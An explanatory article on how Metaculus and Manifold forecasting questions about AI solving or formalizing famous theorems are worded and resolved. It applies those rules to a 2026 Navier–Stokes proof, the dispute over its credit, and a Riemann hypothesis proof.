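# Forecasting questions on when AI would prove or formalize famous theorems

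## How forecasting platforms turn an open theorem into a question

Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) and mathematics ask people to estimate whether, or when, a computer system will reach a particular result, such as a solution to a famous open problem, a new theorem good enough for a journal, or a computer-checkable version of a landmark proof. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have answered such questions since 2020, and users of Manifold, a newer site for betting play money, have added many more. Several of these events happened in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Each question's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, determine whether any of these results counts.

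### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads to the claim (Fortune, 2026). A counterexample is a case in which the conjecture fails, and one is enough to refute it. For instance, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking billions of even numbers without finding a counterexample does not prove it.

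"Solving" a problem can mean either proving a statement or disproving it. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explains that to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematician must show that the equations always have smooth solutions or find one situation in which they do not. The second route also requires a proof that the breakdown occurs. Some forecasting questions also allow for undecidability, where the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the statement.

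Mathematicians have usually checked proofs by reading them, but a formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check step by step. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a proof assistant (a language together with its checker) that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Lean users share a human-reviewed library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib, so they don't have to define prime numbers or rebuild calculus from scratch. If a forecasting question requires a theorem to be in Mathlib, it can't resolve yes until someone has formalized the proof and reviewers have accepted it.

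Formalization means rewriting a known proof so that a proof assistant can check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that participants in a June 2025 workshop completed a Lean proof of the prime number theorem. The theorem, proved in 1896, describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The project already had a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how they depend on each other, and volunteers had been working through it on weekends. During the workshop's second week, the group spent five eight-hour days on the remaining statements.

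Proving an open conjecture differs from formalizing a known proof because nobody has a blueprint and the statement may be false. For years this made formalization look like the slower, duller job that followed a discovery. Now formalization can come first. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it. He added that researchers had begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

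Lean can check that a proof is correct, but it can't judge whether the theorem is important. Alex Kontorovich, one of the workshop's leaders, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting. A forecasting question about a "major" or "publishable" theorem therefore still needs a human judge. Lean also can't detect that someone has translated the problem incorrectly. Readers who commented on Fortnow's post at Computational Complexity thought a flawless proof of the wrong statement was more likely than an error caused by a bug in the software.

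### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus asks each user for a probability and combines the answers into a community prediction. Its users do not buy shares or stake money, which is why Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* rejects the label "prediction market". According to the Metaculus FAQ, the site ranks each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest, gives the newer ones more weight and takes a median. Bot forecasts do not count by default.

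The weight of the forecast in position *n* is proportional to e^√n, which strongly favors recent forecasts. If 230 people have standing forecasts on a question, the newest one weighs about 175 times as much as the hundredth-oldest, and the newest nineteen or so carry half of the total weight. The community prediction can therefore move sharply after fifteen or twenty people react to news, and it can also stay unchanged if nobody returns to update their forecast. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast that its owner has not renewed within a tenth of the question's lifetime. Because the community prediction is a median, one extreme forecast has little effect on it.

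Any user may propose a question, but moderators select and edit the proposals, and the author cannot change the text once forecasting has begun. Staff then decide the outcome using the resolution criteria. They consider the background section, where authors tend to explain why a theorem matters, only if the criteria are incomplete. "Before 2030" means before midnight UTC on January 1, 2030. If a question asks when something will happen, the answer is the date on which the events met the criteria, even if staff decide later. The two dates could be far apart for a proof that experts take months to check.

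Metaculus staff can also decline to resolve a question Yes or No. They resolve it as "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and "annul" it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't fit them. They may clarify an open question, but they put fairness to existing forecasters first and try not to change its meaning. Metaculus also cautions in its FAQ that a heavy burden of proof tilts a yes/no question toward No. This applies well to mathematics, where a theorem may be proved and widely accepted without the specific evidence a question requires.

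### How Manifold sets a price

On Manifold, users trade shares in an outcome with play money called mana, which they cannot convert to cash. Each share in the correct outcome pays one mana when the question resolves, so the market price works as a probability. At 75%, according to the Manifold FAQ, traders are willing to spend up to 75 mana for a return of 100 if they are right. Someone who thinks the true chance is 85% expects to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. Manifold fills each trade first from other users' standing offers and then through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.

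A market price is where trading last stopped, not an average of opinions. In a market with little mana behind it, one confident person can move the price a long way. Many questions about mathematics have only a few dozen traders, so a change of several points may reflect one purchase.

Manifold differs from Metaculus most in who decides how a question resolves. Anyone can create a Manifold question, and the creator normally resolves it, using personal judgment where the rules don't settle the answer. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made outdated. Creators usually do this in the comments, and an AI tool adds a dated summary of only some of these comments to the question's description, so a trader who reads only the description can miss a ruling that decides the question. In February 2025 one user opened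 a market, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, on how often the tool would add their comments.

Manifold's rules let moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If a question's creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on a reading. If they can't, they cancel the market and traders get their mana back. Creators may trade on their own questions. If a creator profits from a doubtful resolution, moderators are to give the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is obvious. All this makes Manifold quick and flexible, but its prices partly reflect how traders expect a question's creator to interpret the criteria.

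### Three question formats

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question with a deadline. One example is Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, about the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. It traded at 31% in July 2025. Metaculus users answer the same kind of question by choosing a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%.

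Forecasters answer a date question with a probability distribution, drawn as one or more bell curves over a range of years. Metaculus reports the median of the community's distribution, the date with half the probability on either side, and the dates that mark off the earliest and latest quarters. The median alone can mislead. In July 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), another question about the Millennium problems, had a median of July 2036 but put 27.8% of its probability before 2030. That is close to Manifold's 31%, although the questions had different rules, and the median alone would make the Metaculus forecasters seem far more cautious. The distribution put another 8.6% after 2070, the last year on the scale.

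The remaining format is a list of separate options, such as several problems or several deadlines. The probabilities must add up to 100% if exactly one option can be right, but if several can be right, each option is a separate question, and Metaculus calls the set a question group. On November 23, 2025, the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) linked to a question group on when anybody, human or machine, would solve the remaining Millennium problems. The median forecast was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and September 2072 for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

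Separate options can have inconsistent probabilities. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has an option for each year. Any proof in time for 2032 is also in time for 2033, so the probability for 2033 should be at least as high. An undated copy of the market has 68% for 2032 and 66% for 2033. Traders had not corrected this, and gaps of a few points in thin markets deserve little weight.

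### One question taken apart

Manifold's question *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* had eleven traders and a market probability of 49% on March 7, 2026.

For the event to occur, a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, must be solved by the end of 2027. Only problems in the highest of the collection's four difficulty levels, "Breakthrough", qualify. One example is to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that passing the string through itself once would untie it.

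The market has no clause on evidence, so in practice the evidence comes from Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a verifier for the problem tests each proposed solution. If the verifier accepts it, the group records this on the problem's page, but it adds the solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. The market's rules do not specify which of these steps is enough, and the choice could decide whether a solution that arrived in the last days of 2027 counts.

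An AI must solve a problem before any human does. In January 2026 a trader asked what would happen if people and AI worked together, and whether problems that Epoch AI later added to its list would count. The creator replied that later additions would count and that Epoch AI would determine who deserved the credit. If Epoch AI was unclear, the creator would decide. The original text had not named a judge or made clear whether the question covered later additions. Such a reply can change the value of a share even when there is no mathematical news.

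### Where the wording gives way

Longer rules help only partly. A reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely they are to differ from the headline question that readers care about. Questions about AI and theorems tend to have this problem at four points.

An AI may "solve" a problem by rediscovering a solution already in the literature, so the question's rules must specify whether that counts. Quanta Magazine reports that some of the Erdős problems, a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website tracks, changed from "open" to "solved" for this reason. The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. Metaculus staff resolved a question about a Facebook feature as ambiguous because, unknown to the question's author, the company had introduced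 the feature before the question opened.

An autonomy clause limits how much people may help the AI. Help can range from choosing the problem to repairing the argument. The Manifold market on the Millennium problems permits humans to train and prompt the model but not to contribute new mathematical insights. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether humans had contributed such insights without a full record of the work.

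A prose proof and a formal proof of the same theorem may appear at different times, so a question that requires only "a proof" can have two plausible resolution dates. A computer may verify a formal proof long before peer review begins, or a prose proof may convince specialists while its Lean version is unfinished.

A famous problem may also have several versions, and an AI may settle one that the question's author did not have in mind. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine. One remedy is to write the statement in Lean before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,615 problem statements in Lean, 1,029 of them open conjectures, and the project's page lists clarifying the precise meaning of conjectures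 among its goals. A forecasting question could cite one of these statements to specify exactly what an AI has to prove, provided the Lean translation is correct.

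## Questions on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem

Metaculus users have been forecasting since August 2020 whether an AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Six of the seven were open at the time, because Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether that solution counts depends on the question. Some questions require only that an AI solve a problem, while others also require a journal paper or an argument with no human contribution.

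### Three questions on Metaculus

The oldest and shortest question is "Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?" Isinlor wrote it, and it opened on August 14, 2020 and closes at the end of 2029. The community prediction was 40% in November 2024 and 38% a year later, when 230 people had made forecasts. Better AI does not necessarily raise the probability, because it also speeds up mathematicians who use it, and they might solve the next problem before an AI does so alone. In November 2025, forecasters on a related question gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone, and a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028.

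clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a much closer deadline, July 2025. In November 2024 the 73 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 2.8%, so a few of them were far more hopeful than the rest. The deadline passed without a solution, fourteen months before OpenAI's announcement.

Metaculus opened the strictest of its three questions on this topic in October 2024 and asks forecasters for a date. An AI system "operating independently" must solve a Millennium problem, or show that it is undecidable, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the result.

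| Date of estimate | Forecasters | Median | Probability before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | not shown | October 2039 | not shown |
| Early 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39.3% |
| July 2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 27.8% |
| Mid-2025 (copy stored in June 2026) | 17 | December 2035 | 26.5% |
| August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 | 26.8% |
| November 2025 | 20 | June 2035 | at least 25% |

The latest copy, stored in June 2026, almost certainly contains data from a year earlier. It lists 17 forecasters on Metaculus, but the question already had 18 in August 2025, and the copy's median falls between those of July and August 2025. There is no evidence that forecasters became more pessimistic in the months before the Navier–Stokes proof, although the copy would suggest this if its data were from June 2026.

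The early swings are probably weak evidence about AI. The median moved forward by almost six years between November 2024 and early 2025, when the question had only 14 forecasters on Metaculus, and then back by more than two and a half years by Metaculus' July copy. Under the site's weighting formula, the newest of 14 standing forecasts carries about a sixth of the total weight, so one new forecast could shift the median noticeably. From July to November 2025, the median drifted about a year earlier.

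### Manifold's versions

The Manifold user TobiasH asked the same question as clearthis and Caracoa, with the same deadline, in *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. In January 2025 the market's price was 8%, well above the Metaculus forecast of two months earlier. One possible reason is that betting NO at that price meant tying up 92 mana for almost six months to earn 8. By April the price had fallen to 1%, and the market resolved NO on July 1, 2025.

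TobiasH's rules were fairly generous. At least two reputable papers had to show that an AI had solved a problem, and preprints were acceptable. The AI had to get credit as the primary solver, but people could train and direct it. The Clay Mathematics Institute did not have to recognize the solution, and if mathematicians disputed it, TobiasH could postpone resolving the question until they agreed.

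Manifold's description also mistakenly lists "the Diophantine Equation" in place of P versus NP among the six open problems. A Diophantine equation is any polynomial equation for which one wants whole-number solutions, so the phrase does not name a single problem. The mistake left it unclear whether the title or the list would govern if an AI settled P versus NP that spring, but nobody solved a problem on either list in time.

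Another user, AlanTuring, wrote the market on a solution before 2030, which traded at 31%, and several more with later deadlines and nearly identical rules. On Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was at 50% in February 2026, and *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* was at 84% in October 2025. Under these questions' rules, the evidence must be either a peer-reviewed paper in a recognized scientific journal or a submission that the Clay institute has officially accepted, and it must demonstrate that an AI generated the proof. The autonomy clause bars human insights and lets people curate only "publicly available training data".

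AlanTuring also created two markets on the year of the solution, with titles that differ only in their capital letters. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* resolves to the year the peer-reviewed paper first appears. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also requires peer review, but resolves to the year the paper first became public, even as a preprint. In July 2025 traders gave the years 2025–2029 a 55% chance in the first market and only 31% in the second. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a paper that reaches a journal by 2029 is also public by 2029. The second market also returns everyone's mana if no AI has qualified by 2051, which should have raised its probability for the early years further. With about fifty traders in each market, the 24-point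 gap more likely reflects inattention than any view about journals.

A smaller market, Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, had ten traders and a price of 39% in May 2025. It requires a paper in a reputable mathematics journal and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its autonomy clause, which is weaker than AlanTuring's, requires the AI to be the "principal solver", not just a tool that assists people.

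### Whether AI plus humans counts

On Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a trader asked early on where the line was between an algorithm that works alone and a mathematician who uses a computer for one step, given the many cases in between. The creator answered with examples. The four-color theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 by having a computer check a long list of cases, would not count. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, would count because, in the creator's view, it had learned something about the problem instead of only enumerating possibilities. A correct answer to a simple prompt would also count. The trader objected that these examples gave no way to judge a new case.

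On the 2035 market, one trader bet 100 mana on NO and argued that the price should be 5% at most, since people working with AI would surely solve a problem before AI alone did. Someone replied by comparing the question to protein folding, where people had programmed an AI that then solved the problem. Another trader asked what would happen if an AI played a major role but the prize went to the person who had used it. The answer was "A human cannot provide any part of the solution." On the 2050 market, somebody asked whether a human solution with significant AI assistance would count, and got no reply.

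An older version of the 2035 question was even stricter, ruling out "any human assistance during the solution process" and letting people only build the AI and train it on public knowledge. The current wording also lets them prompt the model. The same Manifold page lists prices, of uncertain date, for two related markets. Traders gave a 40% chance that an AI would solve the next Millennium problem and a 69% chance that AI would be part of the solution. The 29-point gap roughly measures how likely traders thought a joint effort was, and how much the autonomy clause affected the price.

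### What forecasters expected of Navier–Stokes

Of the six open problems, Navier–Stokes looked the most likely to be solved. In November 2025 it led Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* with 4%, ahead of the Riemann hypothesis at 2%. That market's title allowed a solution "with the help of AI". Many people expected Google DeepMind to be first. The company was working with the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano, and newspapers had quoted optimistic forecasts from the people involved. Even so, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* was at 22% in July 2025, with eight traders. OpenAI's proof cannot resolve that market as YES, because the question specifies Serrano and Google DeepMind.

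In December 2025 David Budden made a doubtful claim to have a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* mostly listed ways in which the proof might fail, including a bug in Lean itself. By June 2026 expectations for AI had, if anything, cooled. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported on new results that seemed to favor "a more human path forward".

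### The proof of September 8

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. When ν = 0, the first equation becomes the Euler equation for a fluid without friction. In both cases, mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

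Charles Fefferman wrote the Clay institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever. In C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. The fluid fills infinite space in A and C, and a periodically repeating space in B and D.

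OpenAI's system proved C and D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force f smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that accelerates without limit and rearrange the equation to find the f that would produce it, but that force will usually become infinite too. In the new solution, the other terms of the equation grow without bound but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

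Much of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain. They build a flow in layers, each well behaved by itself, and combine infinitely many of them into a flow that blows up. Mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the larger, slower motions amplify the small, rapid ones, which take over just in time for the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of all the forces could be rough, and versions C and D do not allow a rough force. The AI systems solved this problem.

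OpenAI's account of the work is unusually detailed, which matters for the autonomy clauses. On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems. Separate groups of agents (copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages) received different versions of each problem, so some groups tried to prove Navier–Stokes smoothness while others looked for solutions that break down. Nearly 100 agents then settled a problem from an "easier" list in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

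After this, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and later switched them to a further-trained version of the model. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a cost in the "millions of dollars".

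### The dispute over credit

The rumors concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The two were working together privately, using AI models from both companies. Late on September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published proofs of blowup with a smooth external force for three sets of fluid equations, including Euler's. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, called the work exciting. The proofs did not solve the Millennium problem, because the Euler equations leave out viscosity.

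Buckmaster published a statement with the results. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then concentrated on the outside force, a part of the problem that most experts had ignored. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, without Alpöge, and that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He had been putting the pair's drafts into Codex. He said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the new model on such data.

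OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that "we did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Bubeck also pointed out that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method. But its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

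OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Those two months would include the pair's breakthrough on the Euler equations, which Buckmaster dates to August 15, but not their earlier drafts. The similar method is weak evidence of copying, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

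### A proof without an outside force

On November 20, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. They did so "with heavy AI usage", and the proof had a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations.

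The Navier–Stokes argument uses a different approach from the September proof. It starts with a computer calculation of a flow that almost solves the equations and repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. The next step is a proof that an exact solution lies close to this approximate one. Tao judged the paper readable in a technical sense and its strategy broadly clear, but thought that a properly written proof would take more work. The Euler paper was closer to being a properly written proof.

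This proof answers the question the September result left open. Versions A and B have no outside force, so an unforced blowup can refute them but a breakdown that depends on a force cannot. The unforced blowup also gives a second proof of breakdown in the official sense, because zero force counts as a smooth force.

### The proof under each question's rules

Of these questions, only TobiasH's market has a recorded resolution, and it closed long before the proof. The latest stored price among the others, 50% on AlanTuring's 2035 market, dates from seven months before OpenAI's announcement. The wording of the other questions is therefore the best guide to how they should resolve.

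All of these questions require that somebody has solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI's proof does this under the official problem statement, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". Scientific American reported that some mathematicians might see a loophole, since many experts leave out the outside force when they state the problem. Two days after the announcement, De Domenico (2026) objected in *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that people were treating a proposed solution as an official one. That objection is fair for questions that require official acceptance, but the other questions don't require it, and the Lean check leaves little room for an error in the proof. The loophole objection is weaker because AlanTuring's rules name the Clay problem, which includes statements C and D, and both allow an outside force.

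A creator who insisted on the unforced version would face a different difficulty, because Buckmaster and Alpöge produced that proof with heavy AI assistance and AlanTuring's autonomy clause excludes a mathematician's contribution. Their proof would fit a question about a solution "with the help of AI" much better.

The *autonomy clause* is harder to apply to the September proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, note that the announcement started a debate over what humans and machines had each contributed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the paper's author, but that the paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. OpenAI's staff steered the effort by choosing the problem, noticing that the Euler result mattered, moving the agents and arranging the exchange of ideas. But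 OpenAI describes no mathematical step that came from a person, and it says that the later prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results.

If that account is accurate, the proof probably satisfies AlanTuring's current wording, which allows prompting and bars only new mathematical insights from humans. It would probably fail the older wording, because the staff helped while the problem was being solved. It may or may not meet Metaculus' requirement that the AI be "operating independently". It should easily meet the 2032 market's requirement that the AI be the principal solver.

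The credit dispute could still undermine this reading in two ways. First, if OpenAI's staff told the agents to concentrate on the outside force because they had heard about the pair's approach, a strict creator could call that a human insight. OpenAI's account, that separate groups received all four versions from the beginning, is evidence against this. Second, AlanTuring allows only *publicly available* training data, and Buckmaster's drafts were not public. Read literally, the clause may exclude almost any commercial model, since companies commonly train on some private data, so a creator would have good reason not to enforce it.

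The *evidence clause* is the obstacle to a quick resolution. OpenAI posted a paper, the Lean files and a public code repository, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes, but none of these is a journal publication. The company also said it did not intend to claim the prize, so the Clay route in AlanTuring's rules is less likely to help. AlanTuring's markets, the 2032 market and the stricter Metaculus date question all have to wait for peer review. TobiasH's rules would have accepted preprints but required two papers.

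isinlor's question has neither a journal nor an autonomy clause in its title. On the title alone, YES is the natural answer: Navier–Stokes was the next problem to fall, and an AI produced the proof. Even if Metaculus staff rejected the forced version, the alternatives would be the unforced proof, which also relied heavily on AI, and the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Tao announced in the same post.

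The remaining questions differ in *timing*. The answer to the Metaculus date question is the date by which an AI has solved a problem and a journal has published the result, so a proof from September 2026 could give an answer of 2027 or later. The market on a solution before 2030 resolves YES if a "qualifying proof" becomes publicly available in time, but AlanTuring did not specify whether a journal must also have accepted it by then. This may never matter, since more than three years remain. If peer review lasted until 2030, the year market with the preprint rule would still resolve to 2025–2029, while the similarly named market would resolve to 2030–2049.

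## Questions on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, his company's AI model. Days earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. Traders on Manifold had been betting on who would find the proof and how people and AI would share the work.

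### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict how common they are on average. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the distribution of primes never differs too much from that average, as the mathematician Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x then can't grow much faster than √x. For example, when x is one million, √x is 1,000. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130.

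Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½ and so lies on a single vertical line. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like x^β. A single zero with real part 0.9 would allow errors far larger than √x.

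In December 2024, the 63 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of being true if someone settled it by 2100. They were much less sure about when it would be settled.

### From 2059 to 2035 on Metaculus

In November 2025, the question group linked on isinlor's page had a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, based on only 21 forecasters. Metaculus also has a separate question, number 6494, on when somebody will resolve the hypothesis. According to the mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the question's central estimate was 2035 only days before Alpöge's announcement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026.

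The difference between 2059 and the 2040s is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind, because different people may have answered the two questions. The later change in the estimate is more informative. Between July and November, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Over the same period, the estimate moved at least five years earlier, but it was still about nine years too late.

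Mowshowitz considers it slightly unfair to read the 2035 figure as a current forecast, since many users don't update their numbers. Metaculus withdraws old forecasts automatically, but only after a long time on a question that could stay open for decades. The people who were paying attention in November probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but Mowshowitz doubts that they expected anything like 2026. About a month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested an even later date, 2050, according to Häggström.

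Many people had also cited this problem as an example of something AI would do last. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and in 2026 he was among the first people to check the proof.

### Manifold's questions on who would prove it

Manifold's broadest market on AI and the hypothesis was "AI program resolves Riemann Hypothesis before 2035". It stood at 41.9% in June 2026, with 85 traders, according to Coinrithm, a site that collects prices from prediction markets. This is roughly consistent with the Metaculus forecast a month later, which gave a date in the 2040s.

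A narrower Manifold market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, was at 5% in December 2025. It had fallen to 3% by March 2026 and was still there in April. The first proof is the one made public earliest, so the market resolves NO automatically if another entity publishes a valid proof before OpenAI does. OpenAI's proof can come from its researchers or from people with privileged access to its unreleased models and computers. A disproof or a proof that the question is undecidable also counts.

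One trader pointed out that proving the hypothesis undecidable would also show that it is true. If it were false, some zero would lie off the critical line, and a long enough computation would find that zero and disprove the hypothesis.

The traders on Manifold also reacted to a video clip in which Greg Brockman of OpenAI apparently guessed that a proof would take two to five years. One of them called this "content-free nonsense". Another put the chance that OpenAI would be first at less than one in 100,000 for the year and less than one in 1,000 for the next five years, and added that it wasn't worth tying up mana for so long. The bet on NO was right, though the reason the trader gave had little to do with the outcome.

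Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* is the market most directly about the division of labor between humans and AI. Its options are a human proof without significant AI assistance, a proof that an AI generates "(mostly) independently", a proof with substantial contributions from both, and no proof. The market has two stored sets of prices.

| Option | Copy from October 2025 (20 traders) | Copy from February 2026 (16 traders) |
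|---|---|---|
| Pure human effort | 3% | 1.7% |
| AI model | 3% | 3% |
| Human–AI collaboration | 8% | 20% |
| No proof | 86% | 75% |

The chance of a collaboration on Manifold probably fell from 20% to 8%. In date order, the copies show a rise over the winter, but the later one, from February, probably contains older prices. It has fewer traders and less total trading than the earlier copy, 282 mana against 363, and both figures normally only go up.

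The "no proof" option's price of 75% or 86% is also not a usable probability. If nobody produces a qualifying proof in time, the market resolves N/A and everyone gets their mana back, so a trader who buys "no proof" can lose mana but never win any. The remaining options are more informative if one assumes that a proof arrives. Collaboration then has a 57% chance in the October copy and an 81% chance in the February one, and it was the traders' favorite by a wide margin in both.

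### An AI that only had to write the proof

Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* attracted far more trading than these, about 190,000 mana from 178 traders. Its deadline was the end of 2025, and its price that December was 1%. The market would have resolved YES even if a human had found the proof, as long as the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted it and an AI could write it out when asked.

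The creator's replies to traders made this rule even looser. The AI could browse the internet, and a model trained on the human paper could qualify by printing it word for word. Somebody objected that the question had become "Will the Riemann hypothesis be proven", since copying would be almost certain once a proof existed. The creator disagreed because of the timing, estimating six months for peer review, another six for wider expert review, and six to twelve for the proof to get into a model's training data.

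The low price on this market implies that traders expected neither a human nor an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in time. A high price would have been weak evidence of AI's ability to do mathematics, because traders might have expected a human to find the proof.

### Two partial results

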